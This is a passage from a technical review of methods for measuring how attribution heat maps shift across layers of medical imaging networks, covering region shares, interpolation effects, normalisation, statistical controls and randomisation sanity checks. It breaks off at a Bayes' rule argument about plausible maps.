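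The pneumonia study keeps only the top 20% of heat values before computing its ratio. This removes weak background heat, but it also removes any region that contributes weakly over a wide area. *Focal Cortical Dysplasia Type II Detection Using Cross Modality Transfer Learning* (2025), on a brain malformation that causes epilepsy, uses a "Heat-Score" that compares a region with the background:

$$\text{Heat-Score} = \frac{\text{mean heat in the region} - \text{mean heat in the background}}{\text{standard deviation of heat in the background}}.$$

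The score is useful when doctors can mark a suspicious area but can't outline the malformation exactly. It is less suitable for comparing layers because a smoother background raises the score even if the average heat stays the same. If the region averages 0.6 and the background 0.1, the score is 5 when the background's standard deviation is 0.1 and 10 when it is 0.05.

### Heat that crosses a border during enlargement

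Most studies enlarge each map to the size of the image before they apply the outlines. *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025), for instance, enlarges a 7 by 7 map to 224 by 224 pixels and then analyses six lung zones. Even if the zones divided the whole image evenly, each would be only 3.5 cells of the original map wide and 2.3 cells high, so many cells would straddle a border.

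Enlargement moves heat over these borders. Suppose a square heart is 96 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, so that it covers exactly 3 by 3 cells of a 7 by 7 map. All nine cells have a heat of 1 and all the others are 0. Bilinear interpolation, the usual way of enlarging a map, makes the heat fall gradually from the centre of the last hot cell to the centre of the first cold one. The border lies halfway between the two, so some heat ends up outside the heart. With cells $w$ pixels wide, the share that stays inside is

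$$s = \left(1 - \frac{w}{4 \times 96}\right)^2.$$

The table applies this to four layers whose heat fills the heart exactly before enlargement.

| Size of map | Width of cell (pixels) | Heat in the heart after enlargement (%) | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 4 | 97.9 | 5.33 |
| 28 × 28 | 8 | 95.9 | 5.22 |
| 14 × 14 | 16 | 91.8 | 5.00 |
| 7 × 7 | 32 | 84.0 | 4.57 |

Heat appears to leave the heart in deeper layers, although only the grid has changed. If everything except the heart is hot, the heart's share instead rises from 0.5% on the finest grid to 3.6% on the coarsest.

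One remedy is to compare all the layers on the coarsest grid. Researchers average the finer maps down to 7 by 7 and work out what fraction $a_i$ of each cell the region covers. The region share becomes

$$s_l(R) = \frac{\sum_i a_i H^l_i}{\sum_i H^l_i}.$$

In the example, this gives 100% at every layer. But it splits a border cell's heat between regions by area, even if the network used only one side of the cell. It also can't measure small structures properly. A tumour 20 pixels wide covers at most 39% of a 32-pixel cell, so its share can't exceed 39% even if that cell holds all the heat.

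Another useful check is to shift the outlines by half a cell in each direction and see how much the result changes. If a shift of 16 pixels removes the difference between two layers, the difference is too small to interpret. None of these steps corrects for receptive fields, which mean that a cell's value can depend on pixels far outside its own square.

### Comparing whole maps

Region shares change only when focus moves across a region's outline. To compare whole maps, researchers can divide each map by its total, so that its values add up to 1, and treat the result as a probability distribution. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) does this to compare heat maps with known correct answers. The same calculations work for maps from two layers once they are on a common grid.

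Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the scaled heat at position $i$ on the earlier and later map, and let $x_i$ be the coordinates of that position. The centroid is the map's centre of gravity, and its displacement is

$$d = \Big\lVert \sum_i q_i x_i - \sum_i p_i x_i \Big\rVert.$$

Tracking the centroid gives a distance in pixels but ignores how the heat is distributed. Equal heat on both lungs has its centroid between them, near the heart. If all the heat then moved to the heart, the centroid would barely move.

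Entropy measures how widely the heat is spread:

$$E(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 when one position has all the heat and highest when every position has the same amount. It does not measure location, so a small hot spot has the same entropy in an empty corner as on a tumour. It also depends on the size of the grid. If software enlarges a map with a single hot cell to 224 by 224 pixels without smoothing, the entropy is 26% of the maximum for a 56 by 56 map and 64% for a 7 by 7 map. A late layer can therefore look less focused only because its cells are larger.

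The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how little two maps overlap. It compares each with their average, $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

It runs from 0 for identical maps to 1 for maps with no overlap. Once the maps no longer overlap, the distance between their hot spots does not affect the value.

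The earth mover's distance takes that distance into account. It treats one map as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to rearrange them into the other. If $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved from position $i$ to position $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, then

$$\mathrm{EMD}(p,q) = \min_{f \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij} d_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j f_{ij} = p_i, \quad \sum_i f_{ij} = q_j.$$

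The table shows how the four measures respond to simple changes on a 7 by 7 map with cells 32 pixels apart. Each change starts from a single hot cell.

| Change | Centroid displacement (pixels) | Change in entropy (bits) | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Earth mover's distance (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves one cell to the right | 32 | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| Moves four cells to the right | 128 | 0 | 1 | 128 |
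| Splits between the cells two to the left and two to the right | 0 | +1 | 1 | 64 |
| Spreads evenly over the cell and its left and right neighbours | 0 | +1.58 | 0.46 | 21 |

The earth mover's distance separates all four cases, but it does not account for anatomy. A one-cell move from heart to lung counts the same as a one-cell move within the lung, so the distance should accompany the region shares rather than replace them. The amounts $f_{ij}$ describe how to turn one finished map into the other with the least total movement of heat. Adding them up between organs does not show how information travelled through the network.

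The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) compared maps that predict where people look in a photograph with recorded eye movements. As baselines, they used a uniform map and a map of the eye movements recorded for a different, randomly chosen photograph. Under the earth mover's distance, the other photograph's map scored better than the uniform one (4.59 against 6.35; lower is better for both measures). Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is related to Jensen–Shannon, the uniform map scored much better (2.09 against 6.12).

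The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a huge penalty wherever one map is zero and the other isn't. Software adds a small constant to keep the result finite, but the size of that constant affects the score. This is a serious problem for Grad-CAM maps, which contain many exact zeros. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids it by comparing each map with the average of the two, which is never zero where either map has heat.

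Bylinskii and colleagues also found that histogram intersection, which adds up the overlap of two maps, dropped sharply when the maps had the same centre but different amounts of blur. Jensen–Shannon has a similar weakness. A fine map and a coarse one score as different even when both are centred on the same tumour, as the last row of the table shows.

### Scaling layers separately or together

Before displaying a series of maps, researchers have to decide how to scale their colours. Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2023), in *CAManim*, present software that computes a heat map at every layer of a network and joins the maps into a video. It offers two kinds of scaling, which they call local and global normalization. Local normalization uses the lowest and highest values of each layer:

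$$\tilde H^l_i = \frac{H^l_i - \min_j H^l_j}{\max_j H^l_j - \min_j H^l_j}.$$

Global normalization uses the lowest and highest values found anywhere in the network. Local normalization is suited to finding the hottest places at a given layer, and global normalization to finding the layers with the strongest heat.

Local scaling prevents comparisons of strength between layers because the hottest cell is bright red at every layer, even if its original value was a thousand times lower at one than at another. Global scaling keeps those differences, but a weak layer may look almost blank, and one extreme cell anywhere in the network can darken every other map. In the first block of layers of a DenseNet-161, Kaczmarek and colleagues found small, pattern-like features with local scaling, but the same map was much fainter with global scaling.

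They took the faint map to mean that this block's activations were weak compared with those of other layers. The map may be faint partly because its grid is large. In a network made only of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling, with no added constants, the values of gradient times activation add up to the class score at every layer the whole signal passes through. A 56 by 56 map divides this total among 3,136 cells and a 7 by 7 map among 49, so the average cell on the early map is 64 times weaker. Real networks do include constants, but grid size still affects how bright the cells are. It is therefore better to compare regions by their total heat than by the brightness of their cells.

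Scaling can also change region shares, because it subtracts the lowest value. Suppose the heart covers 20% of the image and has a heat of 2 everywhere, while the rest of the image has a heat of 1. The heart's share is 33%. After local scaling, the heart has a heat of 1 and the rest 0, so its share is 100%. Maps that already contain zeros don't have this problem, but it is safest to calculate shares before scaling for display.

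*A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* describes Grad-CAM maps made at the deepest layer of a brain tumour network and at two later blocks in its decoder. The researchers scaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and defined a mean heat intensity over its positions. After this scaling, the mean measures how hot the average position is relative to the hottest one, not how strong the heat originally was, so a broad, weak map can have a higher mean than a strong map with one sharp peak.

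A video of every layer also gives viewers many chances to find a map they like. Kaczmarek and colleagues scored each layer's map with ROAD, the test that removes the hottest and coldest pixels in turn. For a photograph of a bear and a ResNet-152, the score began at about 0.4, fell in the middle of the network, and peaked at 0.473 at layer 402. They attribute the high early score to maps that marked many small patches across the image, because removing those patches made the bear hard to recognize. The high early score therefore didn't mean that the heat was concentrated on the bear.

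They suggest using these scores to choose the most accurate map from all the layers, but caution that this may increase the risk of confirmation bias. The best of several hundred layers will always score at least as well as the last one. With HiResCAM on a DenseNet-169, the score rose only from 0.452 to 0.463. In several tests on the ResNet-152, the last layer scored almost zero, so the gain looked very large. Kaczmarek and colleagues warn that fully connected and average pooling layers produce meaningless stripes because they have no two-dimensional layout, which may explain the near-zero scores. Researchers should exclude such layers before measuring how focus moves.

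### Controls for a measured movement

A measured shift in focus should be compared with what would happen without any learned strategy. The most important control is an untrained network with the same architecture. If the heart's enrichment rose from 1.1 to 2.5 in the trained network and from 1.1 to 2.3 in untrained ones, training would account for only a small part of the increase. This is a realistic possibility, since Cao and Wu's random networks improved almost as much with depth as trained ones. A more detailed version of this control, cascading randomisation, resets the layers step by step from the output backwards.

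Shuffled masks test whether the heat follows the individual patient's anatomy. Researchers measure each patient's map with another patient's tumour outline. If the enrichment hardly changes, the heat may just lie where tumours are common. Bylinskii and colleagues found a similar bias in eye movements, because people tend to look at the centre of an image. The eye-movement map from an unrelated photograph had a correlation of 0.20 with the map for the right photograph, and a plain blob in the middle of the image reached 0.38. Shuffling works less well for the heart, which is in roughly the same place in everyone, so moving or rotating the outline within the body is a better control.

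Repeating the measurement with a second attribution method, such as HiResCAM alongside Grad-CAM, helps separate the network's behaviour from the method's errors. Agreement between the two is only moderate support, since both use the same gradients. CAManim also includes RandomCAM, which uses random numbers between −1 and 1 in place of a real explanation. If a random version shows the same movement, the weights that are supposed to explain the answer contribute nothing to that movement.

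Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can also differ. A claim about an architecture should therefore hold across several training runs, and testing more patients doesn't make up for training only once. Lepcha and colleagues trained their network three times and averaged the maps. Averaging makes the result steadier, but reporting each run separately would also show how much the runs disagreed.

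Finally, the patient should be the unit of analysis, not the slice or the pixel. Neighbouring slices of one brain look alike, so their heat maps do too. If each of $N$ patients contributes $m$ slices, and measurements from the same patient have a correlation of $\rho$, the data are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent measurements. With 20 patients, 50 slices each and a correlation of 0.8, the 1,000 slices are worth about 25. A study that treated them as 1,000 separate results would greatly exaggerate its certainty.

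A simple way to avoid this is to calculate each patient's change in enrichment from the early layer to the late one, then average the changes. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, in which they draw patients at random, with repeats allowed, recalculate the average, and do this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms a confidence interval. Researchers should also choose the layers and regions in advance or correct for the number of comparisons. Testing 10 regions at 50 layers takes 500 tests, and about 25 of them would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance.

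Even a well-controlled average can hide disagreement between individual maps, as the averages for organ overlap in chest CT did. Reporting how many patients show the movement and how many show the reverse makes such disagreement easier to detect.

### Measurements in medical networks

*MalariAI* reports one of the few measurements of region share at several layers of a convolutional network. It used Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, on correctly classified images of parasites, each 64 by 64 pixels. For each layer tested, it compared the share of heat inside a box around the cell with the box's share of the image area. Only one layer beat this baseline by more than a trivial margin, and its map was just a 4 by 4 grid of squares, each 16 pixels wide.

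The layer one block earlier had a map of the same size but did not clearly beat the baseline, so resolution can't explain the difference. The paper concludes that depth matters too. This control is useful because depth and resolution usually change together. But the test was meant to find a good layer for explanations, and the result doesn't show that the network began to focus on the cell at that layer. The maps may also have become more accurate with depth, because Grad-CAM++ gives each channel one weight for all positions.

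Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026), in *Med-SegLens*, measured something closer to the claimed movement from brain to tumour. They compared early, middle and late layers of SegFormer, a transformer rather than a convolutional network, used to outline brain tumours in children. They measured learned features instead of attributions by training a sparse autoencoder at each depth. This small additional network rebuilds a layer's responses from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

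For each feature, they took the images that activated it most strongly and made a map $h$ of where it was active. If $M$ is the experts' outline of the tumour and $\partial M$ its boundary, they calculated

$$r_{\text{inside}} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in M} h_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} h_{ij}}, \qquad r_{\text{boundary}} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in \partial M} h_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} h_{ij}},$$

with a tiny constant added to the denominators to prevent division by zero. Both are region shares. They also calculated entropy and how deep in the brain the activity lay.

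The early features were spread widely, had high entropy and tended to follow the edge of the brain. In the middle layers, more of the activity lay inside the tumour and along its boundary, and the entropy was lower. The late features had the largest share inside the tumour and the lowest entropy. These measurements support the order that Natekar and colleagues described.

The measurements are still limited because Ahmed and colleagues didn't divide the shares by tumour size. A feature that responds to tumours may be most active in images with large tumours, which would raise its share. Like activation maps, the maps also show only where a feature is active, not whether the final outline depends on it.

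The trend may not carry over to convolutional networks either. The comparison of early, middle and late layers covered only SegFormer, and a U-Net trained for the same task had very different features. In a separate comparison on 100 adult cases, Ahmed and colleagues found that features responding to tumour made up 28.8% of active features in SegFormer but only 2.8% in the U-Net, where background features dominated.

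AdaptAD is a good example of how to measure regions across a group of patients, though it doesn't measure movement between layers. It is also a transformer, and its maps show which parts of the input affected the score for Alzheimer's disease. Lepcha and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the input at each position, took the absolute value, and averaged the results over eight slightly noisy copies of the scan. They scaled each participant's map to add up to 1, calculated the enrichment of 14 brain regions, and bootstrapped over participants to get confidence intervals. The table gives the results for four of the regions, in people the network had classified correctly.

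| Region | Enrichment, Alzheimer's disease (76 people) | Enrichment, cognitively normal (222 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral ventricles | 2.82 | 2.50 |
| Hippocampus | 1.74 | 1.47 |
| Posterior cingulate cortex | 1.59 | 1.22 |
| Thalamus | 1.50 | 1.27 |

The heat lay on regions that change early in the disease, and the frontal pole, which the disease tends not to affect at first, had an enrichment of only 0.32. But the regions ranked in the same order in healthy people. Most of the pattern therefore reflects the regions the network uses in any brain, and only the difference between the columns relates to the disease.

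Lepcha and colleagues also checked whether the maps depended on training for this task. They reset the weights trained for it, kept those learned earlier from ordinary photographs, and recomputed the maps for 30 participants. The reset network's average map had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the trained network's, which is good evidence that the training changed the maps. It is less direct evidence about any one region, because two maps can differ in detail and still have similar heat on the ventricles. Comparing the two networks' enrichments would test whether training changed the heat on a particular region.

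They then measured six other networks on the same kind of scan, five of them three-dimensional convolutional networks. All seven concentrated heat on the ventricles, with enrichments from 2.2 to 4.0. The networks differed more in the medial temporal lobe, the area around the hippocampus where the disease begins. MedicalNet, a convolutional network, had an enrichment of 2.7 there, compared with 1.6 for AdaptAD. Yet MedicalNet was no better at grading the disease, with an average AUROC over the three grades of 0.710, compared with 0.745 for AdaptAD. The network with the least heat in this area ranked in the middle for accuracy.

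## Why heat can move between layers without new evidence

A region's share of the heat can change between two layers even if the later layer adds no new evidence. Convolutions mix neighbouring cells, so the same evidence can move to a different place on the next grid. This is easiest to see with methods whose heat adds up to the same total at every layer, because their maps can differ only in how they divide that total.

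### Passing the score back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score for one answer and divides it among the units that fed into it. It then divides each unit's part among the units that fed into that one, and continues back to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same at every step, a property called conservation. If $R^l_i$ is the relevance of unit $i$ at layer $l$, then

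$$y^c = \dots = \sum_i R^{l+1}_i = \sum_i R^{l}_i = \dots = \sum_i R^{1}_i.$$

The basic rule gives each unit a part in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

Relevance-CAM uses a positive-only version of the basic rule, which leaves out negative weights. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 6 received 4 from one input and −1 from another. The basic rule passes back 8 and −2, while the positive-only version passes back 6 and 0. Both add up to 6, but only the basic rule shows that the second input lowered the unit's response.

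Bach and colleagues warn that conservation alone doesn't make a map meaningful. Suppose a score of 2 is the sum of 5 from one input and −3 from another. A rule that shared out the score in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign, would assign 1.25 to the first input and 0.75 to the second. These still add up to 2, but the second input now seems to support an answer that it counted against.

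### Why gradient times activation keeps the same total

Gradient times activation also conserves the score in a network of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling, as long as the layers have no biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. Let $f_l$ be the part of the network after layer $l$, so that $y^c = f_l(A^l)$. Doubling every response at layer $l$ doubles every weighted sum that follows. ReLU and pooling pass the factor of two along unchanged, so the score doubles as well. The same holds for any positive factor $t$:

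$$f_l(tA^l) = t\, f_l(A^l).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and then setting $t = 1$ gives

$$\sum_{i,j,k} g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij} = y^c.$$

The left side is the total heat on the map for layer $l$. The argument works for any layer, so every map has the same total. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove the result for the pixels of the image. In such a network, gradient times activation gives the same map as LRP's basic rule.

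The layer has to carry the whole signal, because the sum leaves out anything that bypasses the layer through a skip connection. The score must also be taken before softmax, because softmax outputs don't double when the inputs do.

Most real networks have biases, and these break the equality. The biases before layer $l$ have already affected its responses, but those after it contribute to the score separately:

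$$y^c = \sum_{i,j,k} g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij} + \sum_{b} b\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial b},$$

where the second sum covers every bias after layer $l$. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) adds a practical condition: the network must be in evaluation mode. Otherwise dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, would give the forward and backward passes different networks.

The total heat at a layer can differ greatly from the network's score. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, calculated the total at 18 depths of a ResNet-50 for a photograph of a gazelle. The network's score for "gazelle" was 18.3, but many of the totals were negative. Grabska-Barwińska then reduced the biases to zero and retrained the network, which recovered more than 99% of its performance. The total at every depth then equalled the new score of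 20.2.

In the original ResNet-50, large areas of the map tended to switch between positive and negative from layer to layer. If a researcher sets negative values to zero, such an area disappears from one map and comes back in the next, which looks like a shift in focus. The maps from the network without biases matched the gazelle's position better at all depths. But removing the biases did not improve Grabska-Barwińska's best maps, so an exact total isn't necessary for a useful picture.

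Biases matter more in some networks than in others. Grabska-Barwińska set the biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers without retraining them. This ruined most of the modern ones but hardly affected VGG-16. All the sensitive networks used batch normalization, which rescales each channel with averages collected during training. Srinivas and Fleuret count these averages as hidden biases and found that they are often much larger than the ordinary biases.

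Biases also carry information about the image, because the image determines which biases pass through the ReLUs. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the bias part of the score alone correctly classified more than 30% of test images in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

### The same evidence in different cells

A small made-up network shows how heat can move while the total stays the same. Four cells in a row, two over the heart and two over the lung, hold the values 0, 4, 0 and 0. The next layer replaces each cell with the average of itself and its two neighbours, counting anything beyond the ends as zero. The network's output is the sum of the new values.

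| Layer | Heart | Heart | Lung | Lung | Total heat | Heart's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before averaging | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 100 |
| After averaging | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 0 | 4 | 67 |

Each number in the table is both a cell's response and its heat under gradient times activation. After averaging, each cell counts once towards the answer, so its gradient is 1. Before averaging, the cell with the 4 contributes a third of its value to each of three averages, so its gradient is also 1.

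The heart's region share falls from 100% to 67%, even though the answer stays at 4 and comes entirely from one heart cell. The lung's own values are zero and contribute nothing, but someone comparing the two maps might conclude that the network had begun to use evidence from the lung.

Other filters can move heat further. If the filter copied each cell's left neighbour instead of averaging, the new values would be 0, 0, 4 and 0. The heart's share would fall from 100% to zero, while the answer and the evidence would again stay the same. Biases can also add heat. If the averaging layer added 1 to every cell, the values would be 7/3, 7/3, 7/3 and 1, and the heart's share would be 58%. Part of the lung's heat would then come from the bias, which is the same for every patient.

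A shift in focus therefore needs further explanation only if it is larger than the filters between the two layers would produce alone. The receptive field limits how far those filters can move heat. In VGG-16, a cell at the end of block 5 draws on a patch 40 cells wide at the end of block 3, where the cells are 4 pixels apart, so heat can appear up to 78 pixels from where it was without any new evidence. That is about a third of the width of a 224-pixel image.

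Most heat will move much less than this, because the centre of a receptive field has the most influence. Untrained copies of the network give a more realistic idea of the usual spread. Researchers can also blur the early map as much as the layers in between would, then recalculate the region shares. In the four-cell example, blurring accounts for a fall to 67%. A fall to 20% would need another cause, which could be an off-centre filter rather than a new step in the decision.

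### Randomising the network from the last layer backwards

A map can have the right total and still be almost unaffected by some of the layers that produced the answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this with cascading randomisation, which replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers one layer at a time. They randomised the last layer, made a new map of the same image, and compared it with the original. They then randomised the layer before it as well, and continued until no trained weights were left, which took 17 steps for the ImageNet classifier Inception v3.

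Randomizing the weights in a network's last layers makes its scores meaningless, so a map that explains those scores should change.

| Method | Effect on the map |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed |
| Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer | Changed |
| Gradient times input | Looked similar, but the signs no longer matched |
| Integrated Gradients | Looked similar, but the signs no longer matched |
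| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed |

Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients over a series of faded versions of the image. Adebayo and colleagues got similar results when they randomised only one layer at a time.

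In a second experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks to memorize more than 95% of the wrong labels. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. But guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence, even though the network had never learned what a zero looks like.

Gradient times input gave mixed results because the image is one of the two factors. Where a pixel is zero, the heat is also zero, whatever the weights are. The outline of a bird therefore remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception v3. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication by the image, Integrated Gradients clearly responded to the randomisation.

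Gradient times activation at a hidden layer has the same weakness, because it multiplies by the layer's responses. If a layer responds strongly to the edge of the skull, the skull will probably stand out on the map even when the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which involves no training, can produce pictures much like some heat maps. A map that follows the anatomy closely may therefore reflect the scan more than the network's decision.

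### Why some maps ignore later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same problem in several methods besides guided backpropagation. They tested methods that replace the gradient with a custom rule for passing relevance back, including the positive-only version of LRP and excitation backpropagation. All but two produced nearly the same map after the later layers were randomised.

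For the positive-only rule, they proved why. The rule for each layer amounts to multiplying the relevance by a table of numbers, or matrix, and none of the numbers is negative. Passing relevance back through many layers means multiplying by many such matrices. Under mild conditions, the product approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form $C = c\,\gamma^{T}$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed lists of numbers. Whatever relevance $v$ goes in at the top, the result is

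$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^{T} v).$$

The bracketed term is a single number, so $v$ can change the overall strength or sign of the map but not its pattern. Once a researcher rescales the map for display, the later layers have almost no visible effect.

Suppose a heat map has two cells, left and right, and each layer passes 60% of a cell's relevance to the same cell in the previous layer and 40% to the other cell. The relevance for the answer "tumour" starts entirely in the left cell, and the relevance for "healthy" starts entirely in the right cell.

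| Layers passed back through | Relevance on the left for "tumour" (%) | Relevance on the left for "healthy" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 52 | 48 |
| 3 | 50.4 | 49.6 |

After three layers, the maps for opposite answers are almost identical. Negative values can prevent this. If each layer passed back 150% to the same cell and −50% to the other, the totals would still stay the same, but the two maps would differ more with each layer.

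Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 images with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. In one test, they made one heat map for the correct class and another for a randomly chosen class, then compared the two using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that approach rank one and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In a photograph containing a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, positive-only LRP gave nearly the same map for both animals.

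In another test, they left the network intact but sent two sets of random relevance back from a late layer. They measured the cosine similarity of the resulting maps, which is 1 if two maps have the same pattern. Nearly all the modified methods reached at least 0.99. In the six-layer network, the median for positive-only LRP was above 0.999999, so the problem doesn't require a very deep network.

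LRP's basic rule and DeepLIFT were the exceptions. DeepLIFT compares the network's responses to an image with its responses to a reference, such as a blurred copy, and passes the differences back. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed like the rest. Methods that use ordinary gradients, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, don't have the problem, and neither do methods that only change the image and measure how the output changes.

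The theorem applies less strongly to some convolutional layers. A 1 by 1 convolution doesn't mix positions, so the blending happens separately at each one. Larger filters blend the whole map more slowly than a fully connected layer does. One popular compromise uses LRP's basic rule in the fully connected layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional ones. With this combination, the last layers of VGG-16 could strengthen or weaken broad areas of the map but couldn't change which details stood out within an area.

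Sixt and colleagues examined two methods that, like Relevance-CAM, contrast the chosen class with its competitors. The contrast made the maps more sensitive to the class, but it didn't stop the later layers' influence from fading.

They also found a programming error in the earlier study by Adebayo and colleagues. The error had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. With the error fixed, the maps change when the early layers are randomized, but they still do not depend on the last layers.

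### Objections to the randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) made the main reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had helped to invent LRP, some versions of which do badly on the tests. They agree that a map should depend on the network's weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much the maps change.

One reason is that noisy heat maps score too well on tests that use structural similarity. Two unrelated random patterns have almost no structural similarity, so a method that drew random dots would look extremely sensitive to the network. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, so these tests unfairly favor gradient-based methods.

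Randomising the last layers also doesn't erase what the early layers respond to. Suppose one group of responses is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and both feed into a unit with random weights. Binder and colleagues prove that if the strong group raises the unit's value, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of raising it more. Strong responses therefore tend to dominate both before and after randomisation. When they randomised the later layers of a VGG-16, plain areas such as grass and the surface of a lake stayed cold on the LRP maps because the intact early layers barely responded to them.

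Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones, because much of the signal went around the randomised layer. An accurate heat map should hardly change in that case.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation rankings with those from a test that replaced the hottest patches of an image with blurred copies and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient methods on this test, whereas they had ranked below them under randomisation. They concluded that randomisation should be used only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map.

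These objections don't remove the problem Sixt and colleagues identified. Their comparison of the maps for a cat and a dog uses no random weights, so responses that survive randomization can't explain why the two maps look the same. The rank-one proof doesn't depend on SSIM.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it. This made gradient methods look less sensitive, as expected if noise had inflated their apparent sensitivity. The other randomises the entire network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, which avoids comparing two maps directly.

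The repairs changed the rankings considerably. Under the complexity version, guided backpropagation moved ahead of the plain gradient. But neither version was fully reliable, and in some settings the complexity version ranked Grad-CAM slightly below a map of random numbers. All ten methods changed to some degree under randomisation, so Hedström and colleagues say that all of them pass the yes-or-no test. That test is easy to pass, since a map can change measurably and still be nearly the same for every class.

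Researchers still use randomisation in 2026, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports only the result for a fully random network and omits SSIM because of criticism by Binder and colleagues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls for at least one randomisation check alongside separate tests of faithfulness and stability. It advises against basing strong claims about a network's reasoning only on a method largely insensitive to the weights.

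The choice of similarity measure remains a problem because different measures can give conflicting results. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps from a variant of LRP before and after. Their rank correlation was about 1.00, which suggests no change, but their SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) ran a similar test on a vision transformer for medical images. The network's built-in maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their hottest 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values can have a high cosine similarity even when their hot spots are in different places, so a study of focus should at least compare where the hot spots are.

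### What this means for a series of maps

A map that ignores the later layers can't show how those layers affected the output. It may still mark pixels that matter, as guided backpropagation did in the blurring test, because the early layers filter out much of the background. But if the last few layers distinguish between two types of tumour, the map will look the same for either type.

Such a method can also create a false sequence. In the two-cell example, the earliest map for "tumour" is split almost evenly, and the heat gathers on the left as the maps approach the output, as though the network reached its answer gradually. In a real network, negative weights may keep the two answers distinct from the start, but a rule that drops those weights will still blend the early maps. The early maps are the least specific because relevance has passed through the most layers to reach them.

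Grad-CAM avoids this fault, but Adebayo and colleagues tested it only at the last convolutional layer, so their result doesn't show whether the early maps used in the brain tumour studies avoid it too. Researchers can repeat the check at every layer they want to interpret, by randomising the layers after it and comparing the maps for two different answers. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since Grad-CAM also put heat on parts of an image that the blocked VGG-16 could not use.

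## Clinical studies where plausible heat maps proved little

Researchers in medical imaging often judge a heat map by whether it highlights the areas a doctor would expect. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) calls this plausibility and gives the example of a pneumonia map that marks the parts of the lungs where a radiologist would look for the disease. A plausible map isn't necessarily faithful, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a breast MRI study, warns that looking at a map can't show whether it is.

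How much a plausible map proves depends on how often such maps appear when the claim they are meant to support is false. Let $C$ be the claim, such as "this network uses the lungs", and $H$ the observation that the heat lies in the lungs. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(C\mid H)}{P(\text{not } C\mid H)} = \frac{P(H\mid C)}{P(H\mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}.$$

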